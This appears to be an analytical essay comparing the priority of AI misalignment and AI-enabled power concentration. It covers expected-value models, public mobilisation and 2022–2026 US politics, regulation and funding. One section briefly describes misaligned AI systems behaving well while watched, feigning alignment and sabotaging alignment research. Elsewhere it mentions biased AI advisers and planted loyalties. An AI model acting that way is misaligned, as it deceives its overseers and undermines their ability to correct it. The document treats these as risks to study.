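In the 4-to-1 case, power concentration is the better choice if its early-work multiplier is more than four times that of misalignment. The expected crowd can make the multiplier that large, because early work can improve what later entrants do. If an early entrant makes 20,000 units of later work better by one part in 5,000, she adds the equivalent of 4 units.

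Suppose a legislature is certain to pass a law on powerful AI companies in six years, and everyone who has thought about it wants to measure power by market share. A lawyer who spends this year working out how to limit a president's command over automated police will not make the law more likely to pass. But if the legislature includes her clause, hundreds of officials will later spend their careers enforcing a rule about unchecked power instead of one about prices. This extends Critch's case for preparing technical methods before the public demands them.

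Direction matters for misalignment as well. Improving its 5,000 units by one part in 5,000 adds the equivalent of 1 unit, against 4 on the political side, which cancels misalignment's 4-to-1 lead. The same happens with any totals, because when a contribution consists entirely of improving later work by a fixed percentage, m grows in proportion to E and the size of the crowd drops out of the formula. Someone who plans to do that kind of work should ask in which field she could improve later work by the larger percentage. A field without a settled agenda leaves more room for improvement, but ministers and lobbyists may take less notice of a newcomer than a small research community would.

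Early workers can also draw more people into a field. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes the extreme case, in which each field grows exponentially because of the work already done in it. Adding 1% to the work done so far then makes the total 1% higher at every later date, and m equals E divided by the work done so far. In the example, m is 400 for power concentration and 5 for misalignment. The relative multiplier is 80, and power concentration leads by 20 to 1, as it did on the present-day count.

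Cotton-Barratt put his colleagues' median guesses into both models. In the model without growth, work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable as work aimed at late AI, but in the model with growth, work aimed at late AI was about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at early AI. He thought the truth was somewhere between the two models.

Advocates of the argument from future crowding assume that something close to the model without growth applies to the political risks. They expect newcomers to respond to events and headlines rather than to recruitment, and recruiting someone who would have come a year later adds only a year of work. They can therefore ignore most of the growth effect, but direction is harder to ignore because people who arrive on their own still have to decide what to do.

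Delay may also make influence more expensive. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who divides money between safety research and influence over how companies develop AI. In the model, each unit of money buys less influence as other actors enter the field. Under the best plan, the funder eventually cuts spending on influence more sharply than spending on research, probably because of this competition. That result depends on inputs Cook and Corlouer chose themselves, a month before ChatGPT appeared, so it illustrates the mechanism without showing how strong it is.

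In the model, the chance of success also follows an S-shaped curve, like the one Feng described. With a tenth of the budget, the funder did best to save until it could reach the steep part of the curve. If political reform works this way, dividing by E can get even the direction of the effect wrong, because one more person may be more valuable when many others are working on the problem.

None of this guarantees a high multiplier for political work. Early efforts can also lead the people who join later in the wrong direction, and m would be negative if they led to the premature regulation Karnofsky worries about.

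### Aligned systems and the people who control them

The calculations so far treat the two risks as independent. But a world that avoids an AI takeover and then falls under the permanent rule of a few people has lost much of what alignment researchers hoped to save. Forethought therefore multiplies the chance of avoiding a takeover by the value of a future without one. Lowering the probability of a takeover is worth the reduction times the value of that future, and improving that future is worth the improvement times the chance of avoiding a takeover.

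Two contributors to the note guessed the chance that, without an AI takeover, fewer than twenty people would end up controlling nearly all the world's resources. Their guesses ranged from about 14% to 25%, depending on the person and the date. If that outcome destroyed nearly all the value of the future, V for misalignment would fall by the same percentages. V for power concentration falls by the chance of an AI takeover, which Davidson put at about 10%. These reductions are too similar to reverse a 4-to-1 ranking.

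If many others take up the political risks of AI and succeed, the future that alignment researchers protect becomes more valuable, which strengthens the case for working on misalignment. Work on power concentration becomes more valuable if alignment researchers succeed but few others take up the political risks.

Solving alignment may also make power concentration more likely. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers AI that far outperforms people at all intellectual work. Someone who wants to use such a system to take over a country needs it to follow orders through a long and complicated plan. A badly misaligned system won't do that reliably, but alignment research provides methods for making it reliable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind that raters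 prefer. A developer with other aims can use the same method with different raters. A system's designers are the best placed to misuse it this way, and a government could coerce them into doing so.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung regard this as a tradeoff that depends on circumstances rather than a strict dilemma. Developers could in principle align a system with everyone's interests, but whoever controls the system could use alignment techniques to overwrite its goals. A very capable system that firmly aims to resist misuse might defeat such attempts. However, many safety researchers want systems that people can correct, and people can also redirect such systems towards worse ends.

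They examined only a few techniques and called the matter necessarily speculative, so the size of the effect remains unknown, but even a small effect could matter. Suppose there is a 90% chance of avoiding an AI takeover and, if we do, a 20% chance that a small group takes power. The chance of avoiding both is 72%. A research programme that raises the 90% to 91% and changes nothing else brings the total to 72.8%. If its methods also raise the risk of concentrated power from 20% to 20.5%, the total rises to only about 72.3% and more than half of the gain is lost. An increase to 20.9% would cancel the gain entirely.

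Some work avoids this problem. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that several measures would reduce both risks, including less racing between developers, outside risk assessments before release and clearer liability for harm. They also see no comparably direct route to misuse from technical research on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs. A unit of work that counted fully towards both problems would be worth 25% more than one on misalignment alone in the 4-to-1 case, and 8% more than one on power concentration alone in the 12.5-to-1 case. These gains are modest, so people who know which case they are in should mostly choose the more valuable problem. For people who don't know, shared work reduces the risk of choosing wrongly, because it keeps most of its value in both cases.

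### What the historical record has to supply

History cannot reveal the stakes or the deadline. But the period since late 2022, when ChatGPT brought AI to wide public notice, can help with other terms in the formula:

- The growth of relevant work in each field, measured from the same starting date. Political work has to outgrow work on misalignment by more than the initial gap between them.
- The share of new political work that bears on unchecked power, to compare with the break-even share for the totals people actually expect.
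- The delay between public attention and relevant work, since a crowd that takes ten years to organise adds nothing to E if the deadline is five years away.
- The extent to which newcomers adopted the questions and proposals of people who started earlier. This is the best available evidence on whether an early entrant can direct a crowd, and so on the size of m.

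## Why would others respond to AI power, and what could stop them?

Most people who hold power today would lose it if someone used AI to rule without checks. Legislators' votes would change nothing, nobody would enforce judges' rulings, and rival firms would lose their markets. These people would have reason to resist even if they didn't care about the distant future. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives this as one reason power might stay distributed by default. Voters, civil society and the media will try hard to keep newcomers from taking their power, provided they can tell what is going on.

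They also have tools. Competition authorities can block mergers, courts can overturn decrees, and lawyers, historians and political scientists have studied unchecked power for centuries. An antitrust lawyer who becomes alarmed about an AI company can immediately use a statute she already knows, without the years of training that alignment research takes. This is probably the best reason to expect help to arrive faster for political risks than for misalignment.

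### Sleepwalk bias

Forecasters often leave such reactions out. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, named the mistake of predicting that people will do too little to prevent a disaster, when under pressure they usually act. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do too little to avert a revolution. Before 2000, many people feared that computers would fail when the date changed, but programmers fixed the serious faults in time.

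Schubert suggested two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. People also confuse predictions with warnings, so someone who says that a catastrophe is coming may only mean that it will come unless others act.

Readers replied with disasters that people had time to prevent. The crisis of 1914 went on for more than a month before it became a world war, and traders before 2008 trusted the authorities to have solved the problem of recessions. Trading examples can't show how common the bias is. That would take a representative sample of past forecasts, which, as one reader noted, is hard to collect. Schubert claimed only that people expect sleepwalking more often than it happens, and later added five conditions that make it more likely:

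- The catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react.
- People cannot easily see whether it is coming.
- They can see it, but more immediate concerns matter more to them, especially to voters.
- Conflict or free-riding gets in the way of cooperation.
- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

AI-enabled power concentration could meet at least the first four. It might also weaken the people who would otherwise stop it, a feature missing from the list.

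Schubert also cautioned that optimistic predictions can be self-defeating. If every constitutional lawyer who worries about AI leaves the matter to the others, few will work on it. The argument from future crowding avoids this problem as long as the people who act on it are a small part of the expected crowd. A few hundred career changers would hardly affect how many officials and campaigners work on AI, but they might be a large share of those willing to work on unchecked power.

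### Leaders who want to stay in charge

A debate about slower change also concerned self-interest. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without a coup, because competition would push companies and governments to replace people with AI systems step by step.

Critics on the forum LessWrong replied that people who run organisations will not knowingly give up control. A chief executive can let AI systems do nearly all the work and still keep the final say. Before she changes how her company makes decisions, she can ask an AI adviser whether the change would leave her powerless. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough forum notes, extends this argument to presidents and the heads of AI companies, who are few enough to coordinate and would want truthful advice about their own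 position.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to displace leaders who resist handing over decisions, though nobody knows how strong that pressure would be. If the critics are right that leaders can withstand it, machines are less likely to end up in charge, but there is still little reason to expect that power will stay widely shared. An executive who refuses to surrender control to machines has no similar reason to share it with the employees the machines replaced. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose power while those who own capital or control AI systems keep theirs.

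### Many losers and few winners

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a large group can lose to a small one even when the large group has more at stake in total. Each member of the large group benefits from a successful campaign whether or not she helped, so most don't help. A few people who each stand to gain a lot can organise more easily.

In *The Politics of Problem Solving*, Anzia (2025) reviews later research on the same imbalance and compares two American problems. People who can't afford a home feel the problem directly and know it concerns housing. As their numbers grew, some formed a movement for more building. Underfunded public pensions will also cost people money, through higher taxes or poorer services, but few will trace the loss to decisions about pensions made decades earlier.

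AI job losses seem more like the housing problem, and unchecked power more like the pension problem. A translator knows when she has lost her work to a machine, but most people notice no direct loss when machines replace soldiers who might refuse an order. We should therefore expect campaigns about jobs to form more easily than campaigns about who commands automated forces, even if the second issue matters more.

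However, senators, generals and rival AI companies each have a lot to lose from concentrated AI power, and they are organised enough to act without first recruiting millions of people. A rival company may prefer to win the power for itself, though. Hadshar, whom Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed in December 2025, also pointed out that powerful people might accept greater wealth in place of influence. If AI produces enormous returns to capital, many of today's elite could become much richer while losing their influence.

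### Attention that fades

Even a public that mobilises may lose interest. In *Up and down with ecology*, Downs (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" in which a problem suddenly becomes prominent, stays so for a short time and then fades while still largely unresolved. The cycle has five stages: a period before the public notices, alarmed discovery and enthusiasm, a realisation of what progress would require, a gradual loss of interest, and a long aftermath. A cap on how much computing power one company may own could likewise be popular until people learned that it would make a medical service they use more expensive.

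The best reply is that governments create agencies while attention is high, and the agencies remain when it falls. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested this by counting the 2,071 times the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. In five policy areas, including defence and welfare, this activity averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

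That average leaves out housing, which peaked in the 1940s and then returned to about its earlier level. Activity in public works peaked in the 1930s and had stopped by the 1970s. Agencies also reorganise without achieving anything, so the count shows only that government often stays involved.

In environmental policy, the example Downs used, a late response worked. American factories and cities had polluted the air and rivers for generations, yet Peters and Hogwood recorded no federal organisational changes in this area before the 1960s, then 11 in that decade and 22 between 1970 and mid-1982. The Environmental Protection Agency opened in 1970, the year Congress passed a much stronger Clean Air Act, and American air has since become far cleaner.

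In a lecture on why such policy was possible then, Schroeder (2009) argued that the public can defeat special interests if it mobilises with a sense of urgency and sustains the effort. Urgency comes when people see a serious threat to themselves or their families. Attention to pollution later faded, as Downs expected. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern* reports that pollution largely disappeared from the problems people named as the country's biggest, but that the environment had apparently joined education and health as a lasting public concern.

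Public pensions are a case where the response failed. Many American states and cities had promised their employees generous pensions but set aside too little to pay for them. The Great Recession of 2007 to 2009 suddenly made this a political issue, and governors and mayors were the most likely to take it up. By the end of 2025, Anzia described underfunding as a continuing problem that politicians were no longer actively addressing.

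Public-sector unions had the organisation and the incentive to outlast the crisis, and older rules helped them. Most states had passed laws in the late 1960s and early 1970s that require collective bargaining. Under a rule that began with a 1955 California Supreme Court decision and was adopted by several other states, a government cannot reduce the pension terms an employee was hired under for as long as she works there. So by the time the public noticed the problem, the law already protected many of the commitments that had caused it.

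The pension case shows that a response can fail even when voters keep all their rights and have years to use them, though a union defending its members' pensions is very different from a group seizing a country. The success on pollution may also be a poor guide to AI, because people could see the smoke, most of the damage was reversible, and polluters could not take away anyone's ability to vote, sue or strike.

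### Speed and secrecy

Elections and courts are slow. In October 2020, the US Justice Department sued Google over its dominance of internet search, and in August 2024 the judge ruled that the company had broken the law. Americans elect a president every four years. If AI systems began doing AI research and improved themselves within months, one developer could gain a decisive lead between two elections. Hadshar told Qureshi that existing checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed and may not carry over to AI.

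Governments can move much faster in an emergency. Schubert (2023) points out in *Crises reveal centralisation* that many states took control of much of their economies during the Second World War, and that many drastically restricted people and businesses during Covid. He argues that the US government would act if it saw a company's AI as a security threat. His examples make it hard to believe that a company could openly become more powerful than the state without the government reacting.

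But emergency powers usually belong to the executive. A president who takes over the leading AI company has dealt with the threat from its owners, but may now control the means to escape every check on his own power. 80,000 Hours warns that government oversight could make it harder for companies to seize power and easier for officials. Legislatures and courts are meant to stop officials from seizing power, but they act more slowly than the executive. To help them keep up, Hadshar favours making sure that they and investigative journalists have access to the best AI systems.

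People also cannot respond to what they do not know about. An AI company may use its best systems internally before anyone outside has seen them, and its agreements with a government may be classified. The AI systems citizens use to follow the news could give advice that subtly serves the company that built them. 80,000 Hours also describes lobbying in which AI tailors a separate campaign to each member of Congress, offering money and help with re-election. Even an attentive observer might struggle to tell ordinary corruption from a permanent shift in power.

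Large conspiracies tend to leak, which is a good reason to doubt that anyone could hide a seizure of power for long. But leaks are less likely when fewer people are involved, and with AI systems doing the work, a plot that once required thousands of cooperative employees might need only a few. Manipulation by AI advisers could also be weaker than people fear, since people might learn which advisers to trust, as they did with websites. Hadshar thinks people would probably abandon obviously dishonest advisers. She is more worried about mildly biased ones, which people would keep using because they could not follow events without them.

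### When the public loses its leverage

A government has reasons to care about its citizens even when it does not fear losing an election, and Kulveit and colleagues trace these reasons to its need for people. Citizens run the economy and pay taxes, so a government that wants revenue benefits from keeping them healthy and educated. Police officers and soldiers come from the population and can refuse to act against it, and workers can stop working. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, which roughly indicates how much the economy depends on people's work.

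AI could remove each of these dependencies. A government could tax a few AI companies instead of millions of workers, and use machines to watch crowds and carry out orders. A strike has little effect if nobody needs the strikers' labour. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on the government. People could still hold elections, but politicians would have less reason to keep them fair.

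The nearest real examples are rentier states, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and less on taxing their people. Many are autocracies, though political scientists still dispute how much of this is due to oil. Norway was an established democracy before its oil production began in 1971 and remains one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of revenue. But Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in its army, so its experience does not show what happens when a state can do without all three.

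The most popular remedy for lost jobs could make the problem worse. Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income may prevent poverty, but citizens who once funded the state would then depend on it. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because people who have lost their economic power must rely entirely on political power just as the state has less reason to respect it. Campaigners could therefore reduce inequality while leaving the public less able to resist unchecked power.

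Whether the public would act in time depends on whether people become alarmed before they lose their leverage. Layoffs cause both, but the alarm can come first. When a tenth of workers have lost their jobs, the other nine tenths can still strike and pay taxes. If displacement takes decades, voters will see the danger long before they lose the means to act.

That period could be short, since displacement might take only a few years, or people might use it only to bargain over compensation. A government might also automate its security forces before most civilian jobs are automated. It would then stop depending on soldiers while the public still felt secure.

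*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* recommends leaving the gradual risks for later, because people will understand them better as they develop and will have powerful AI to help. It treats coups as urgent because it may be too late to stop them once they are apparent. If everyone were losing control to machines, everyone would have a reason to respond, but a minority that was gaining control would be unlikely to share its AI with people trying to stop it. Waiting to address a gradual risk is also no safer than waiting to address a coup if the gradual process steadily weakens the people who object to it.

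This affects how much we should count on the future crowd. In the earlier example, 20,000 units of political work against 5,000 on misalignment gave misalignment a 4-to-1 lead. Suppose the political work comes after citizens have lost most of their leverage, so each unit achieves a tenth of what it would today. The 20,000 units are then worth 2,000, and power concentration leads by 2.5 to 1. Misalignment keeps its lead only if late political work is more than a quarter as effective as it would be today. Work that does not depend on popular pressure, such as testing AI systems for planted loyalties, would lose less of its effect.

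Nobody has measured how fast this force would decline, and no country has automated enough work to test this. But the possible decline is a reason to begin some political work early, even if many people are certain to take up the problem later. For example, a limit on who may command automated police is easier to pass while the government still needs human officers.

### Does misalignment have a parallel?

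Misalignment could also go unnoticed until it was too late. A capable misaligned system would have a reason to behave well while its developers were watching. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers the possibility that such systems pretend to be aligned and sabotage research that would correct them. No obvious failure would then alarm the public or attract researchers to the problem.

Concealment supports one half of the argument from future crowding and weakens the other. If AI systems hide their failures, fewer people will come to work on misalignment, which supports the prediction that such work will stay scarce. But fewer people will also come to work on power concentration if powerful people hide what they are doing, and that makes the predicted crowding less likely.

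Technical researchers' capacity to respond could fall too. They may come to rely on AI systems for most of their alignment work, and if those systems are sabotaging it, more research will not bring more safety. But AI progress does not remove researchers' skills the way it removes strikers' bargaining power, and trustworthy systems could greatly increase what each researcher achieves. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario in which millions of such systems work on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed. AI could also help citizens through better fact-checking and forecasting, but only if the people who control the best systems give them access.

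## Did governments, civil society and scholars take up AI power and inequality after 2022?

They did, but attention came faster than funding, and enforceable rules came slowest. Americans' concern about AI jumped within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By the November 2026 elections, candidates were campaigning against data centres and ten foundations had promised $500 million for work on AI and society. But most binding measures govern where companies may build or how they may dismiss staff. Few limit AI companies' wealth or influence, and some of the strongest were under way before ChatGPT.

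### A jump in concern, then a plateau

The best repeated measure comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out. It had reached 52% by early August 2023 and was 52% again in June 2026, in a survey of 3,488 adults with a margin of error of 1.8 points. The December 2022 survey is the better baseline because Pew described AI in slightly different words in 2021.

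Almost all of the increase therefore took place in under eight months. Afterwards, the age mix of those concerned changed. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who were concerned rose from 29% in December 2022 to 55% in June 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it rose to 59% in 2023 and then fell to 47%.

Jobs are the clearest political worry. In June 2026, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next twenty years, up from 64% in August 2024. Job loss was already one of the main reasons for concern about AI in 2021, so ChatGPT seems to have spread an existing worry.

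Other polls show that people want the government to act on AI, but don't show which risk concerns them. In a Gallup poll cited in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025), 80% of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant slower AI development. In a CNBC survey of registered voters, reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, 52% thought companies should pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules, and 32% thought they should continue. A voter might want a pause because she fears for her job, dislikes technology billionaires, or thinks nobody can control the next system.

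This is a problem for the argument from future crowding, which depends on the political risks becoming more prominent than misalignment. The polls support premise 1, that the political risks will become salient, at least for jobs. They give much less reason to think that the public separates these risks from misalignment.

### Voters against data centres

AI also became an election issue. In November 2026, Democrats won control of Congress after many of them had campaigned against data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI systems run on. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, describe an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. But the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher among voters' concerns, and CBS News also reported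 in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) that data centres were not the most crucial issue.

Local votes had more direct effects. According to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, 41 measures to restrict data centres were on ballots in ten states, and voters sided against the industry in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Some measures banned or temporarily halted building, while others required voters to approve future projects or gave officials non-binding advice. Counts differ between trackers.

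People mostly oppose data centres for local reasons. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, in which 65% opposed data centres in their own communities, including 52% of Republicans. When asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned environmental damage, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry.

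The campaign against data centres grew so quickly partly because people can easily trace the harm to its cause, as with housing in Anzia's comparison. For the same reason, much of the campaign has little to do with inequality or market dominance.

Opposition to data centres could still affect both AI power and inequality. If enough places refuse to host them, computing power will become scarcer and AI companies may grow more slowly. But analysts quoted by Reuters thought projects might move to other states. Scarcity could also help the companies that already own the most capacity, since newcomers would struggle to build their own.

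Texas shows why it is worth checking whether governments do what they announce. Governor Greg Abbott said in 2026 that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres, but the campaign group Public Citizen then found that it was still issuing some. The state then shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised to halt all data centre construction.

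### Campaign money on both sides

The AI industry responded to the prospect of regulation by spending on elections, mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they stay independent of the candidates. The four biggest outside spenders in the 2022 midterms were all tied to party leaders in Congress, according to The Nation's *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing* (2026). In 2026, two AI networks that had not existed in 2022 were among the biggest single-issue groups.

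Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, gets much of its money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. It wants light federal regulation. Its affiliated nonprofit urged Congress to adopt a White House plan that would override state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's*. Public First, the rival network, supports candidates who want stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) put Public First's funds at $80 million, half from Anthropic.

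Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). CNBC's tally of federal filings up to 20 October is lower, at about $39 million for the groups that want stronger safeguards and $34 million for Leading the Future. Both sides spent most of this money in the primaries. Only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept described in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

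The most expensive race was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City. One candidate, Alex Bores, had written the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent about $8 million opposing him, and an Anthropic-backed group spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost with 35% of the vote to the winner's 39%. Elsewhere, ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, including those who wrote major AI laws in Colorado and California. Of Leading the Future's 48 candidates, 41 won, but many were in safe seats, so its higher success rate is weak evidence that they won because of its money.

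Little of this spending went to advertisements about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes one that praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. In Montana, Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary by 30 points after a super PAC backed by an OpenAI co-founder spent $877,000 on advertisements for his opponent. He said a grassroots candidate could not compete with that kind of money.

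Some promised money never arrived. Brockman dropped a planned donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Innovation Council Action, a group aligned with President Trump, announced in March that it would spend $100 million, but almost three months later Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record of any spending.

Not all of this money should be counted as work on the political risks of AI. Corporate influence is one of those risks, and AI companies and their investors funded both sides of the debate. A company can sincerely favour stricter rules for its industry and still gain influence over the legislators who will write them. The forecast that others will take up an issue also leaves out the people who will oppose them. In the earlier formula, this opposition lowers tractability, because each supporter of a new law achieves less when someone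 else is working to defeat it.

Opponents of a federal AI law also have an easier task than its supporters, because they have several chances to stop it. The law would need majorities in both houses, in practice 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. But Leading the Future could not rely on the politicians it helped. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

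The election itself produced no federal restrictions on AI companies. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and its Democratic majorities can investigate companies without the president's consent. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey promising technology executives so many subpoenas that they would need to plant new forests. Subpoenas could reveal a great deal about these companies, but only legislation or a court order would restrain them.

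### Competition inquiries

Regulators had already collected some of this information. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began studying Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. These three companies, among the largest cloud providers, received shares and other rights in return for supplying the enormous computing power that AI developers need. The partnerships together involved more than $20 billion of investment.

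The FTC's staff found that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to spend billions of dollars on their partners' cloud services. The cloud companies provided money and discounted computing in exchange for equity, some consultation and control rights, and confidential technical and business information. One cloud company called this information a "multi-year crystal ball" into the AI industry's future needs. Staff thought the deals could deprive other developers of computing power and make it hard for OpenAI and Anthropic to switch suppliers. A cloud company could also use what it learned to build competing models.

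The study led to no binding result. Its scope was too narrow for a full legal or economic analysis, so staff did not decide whether any of the deals broke the law. The commission published the report on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office. Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman that month, had set out his objections in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). By August the law firm Troutman (2025) considered the report's significance uncertain, because the new administration's emphasis on American dominance in AI appeared to be changing the commission's priorities.

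European authorities also examined the partnerships without stopping them. In 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was not yet a case for merger review, according to heise's *Microsoft, Google*. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few technology companies. It examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI for over a year, and in March 2025 decided that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation.

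The more substantial restriction came from the older case about Google's search engine. In September 2025 the judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute the search engine or Gemini, its AI app. The case began in 2020, before Gemini existed, so we should not attribute the whole result to alarm about AI.

### Rules about dismissal

Labour law has produced clearer rules than competition policy, though on a narrower question. In December 2021 the European Commission proposed protections for people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders. Under the resulting 2024 directive, only a human may decide to end a rider's contract or close her account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law. New York City also acted before ChatGPT's release, with a 2021 law requiring employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias.

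In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying entirely on automated systems to dismiss or discipline workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2026, the state adopted a ban on firing decisions made by AI alone.

These rules can protect a worker from losing her income because of an unchecked software error. They do little about the job losses that most Americans expect. A warehouse manager can dismiss forty packers because robots now do their work and still comply fully, as long as she makes the decision herself. The rules also do not change who receives the money that the robots save.

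### Unions, churches and campaign groups

Unions can sometimes win binding terms faster than legislators. In May 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Hollywood's screenwriters began a 148-day strike. Their new contract prevents studios from treating AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. The writers already had a union, a contract about to expire and skills the studios still needed. Most people whose jobs are exposed to AI have none of these advantages.

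The Catholic Church's interest in AI predates 2022. In 2020 the Vatican launched a set of ethical principles for AI, which Microsoft and IBM signed. In a January 2025 document, it addressed power more directly, warning about a few companies' control of the main AI applications. That May, Pope Leo XIV linked his choice of name to AI's challenge to labour and to Leo XIII, who had written about workers in the industrial revolution. A pope can bring the subject to the attention of more than a billion Catholics but has no power to regulate companies.

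The AI Now Institute has worked on corporate power for longer than most campaign groups. Researchers founded it in 2017, and by April 2023 it was arguing that AI is fundamentally about the concentration of power in large technology companies. Its *Artificial Power* (2025) traces this concentration to about 2012, when developers found that they could greatly improve AI systems by using more data and computing power. A handful of technology companies controlled most of both, so they could hire the specialists, build the largest systems and buy or finance potential rivals.

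In early 2023 it seemed that new companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic might upset this order. Two years later, as AI Now notes, OpenAI depended on Microsoft, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. The institute therefore wants people to ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful. It regards ChatGPT as a continuation of the earlier trend, and connects its own work to a decade of efforts to restrain the technology companies. On this account, the campaign against AI companies' power began before ChatGPT, though it gained an audience afterwards.

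### The foundations' $500 million

Foundations were also interested before 2022. In January 2017, a group of donors that included the Knight Foundation and Omidyar Network created a $27 million fund for research on the ethics and governance of AI. Humanity AI, a coalition announced in October 2025, has committed far more. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists ten founding members, including Ford, Mellon, Mozilla and Omidyar. The commitment runs for five years and covers five areas chosen by the members: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security.

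The total covers grants that the foundations make individually as well as those from a shared fund. MacArthur, for example, announced its own grants in *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*. The shared fund made its first awards, worth $8 million, in May 2026 and promised another $10 million through an open call. By then, the OpenAI Foundation had awarded about $50 million, mostly in unrestricted grants to 208 community organisations. It has committed another $50 million for 2026, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026). This money may do a lot of good locally, but an AI company's foundation is unlikely to support people who want to reduce the company's influence.

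The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* shows where the first $8 million went. AI Now received $500,000 to work on accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government. TechEquity, a group concerned with how widely the technology industry's wealth is shared, received the same amount. These two grants, an eighth of the money, are the most directly connected to inequality and corporate power. Other grants will train journalists to report on AI, help colleges use it responsibly and support a project on art and collective memory. The largest, $3 million, will fund library discussions about how communities can influence AI.

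If we assume that one person's work for a year costs $150,000, the first $8 million pays for about 53 years of work, and the full $500 million would pay for about 670 people in each of the five years. That would be a large field by the standards of 2017, when $27 million would have paid for a total of 180 years of work at the same rate. But these people would be spread across all five of the coalition's areas, and some of the money may replace grants that the same foundations would have made anyway.

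The coalition chose organisations that already had a record in the field, such as AI Now, which was nine years old when it received its grant. This is encouraging for someone deciding whether to start early, because it suggests that the first groups to work on a problem can influence how later donors spend their money.

### Scholars had started too

Economists were asking the main questions about AI and inequality well before ChatGPT, though the funding and institutions for this work have since grown. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz published a paper in 2017 on what AI could do to incomes and employment. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology set up a task force on the future of work in 2018, and in 2025 it opened a research centre on inequality and work led by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson.

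Some newer work concerns the economic sources of power. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, start from the fact that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero and its producers struggle to earn a return. AI makes it much easier to extract value from what they publish, and most of the gain goes to whoever has the capital and computing power to use information at scale.

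Vincent and colleagues propose that journalists, researchers and artists bargain together over the use of their work to train AI. An entire industry withholding its work might affect an AI company, even though a single writer doing so would not. Because an agreement among thousands of producers to demand payment may look like price-fixing, they ask competition authorities to clarify when such agreements are legal. They argue for collective bargaining but do not test whether producers would join or whether AI companies could manage without them.

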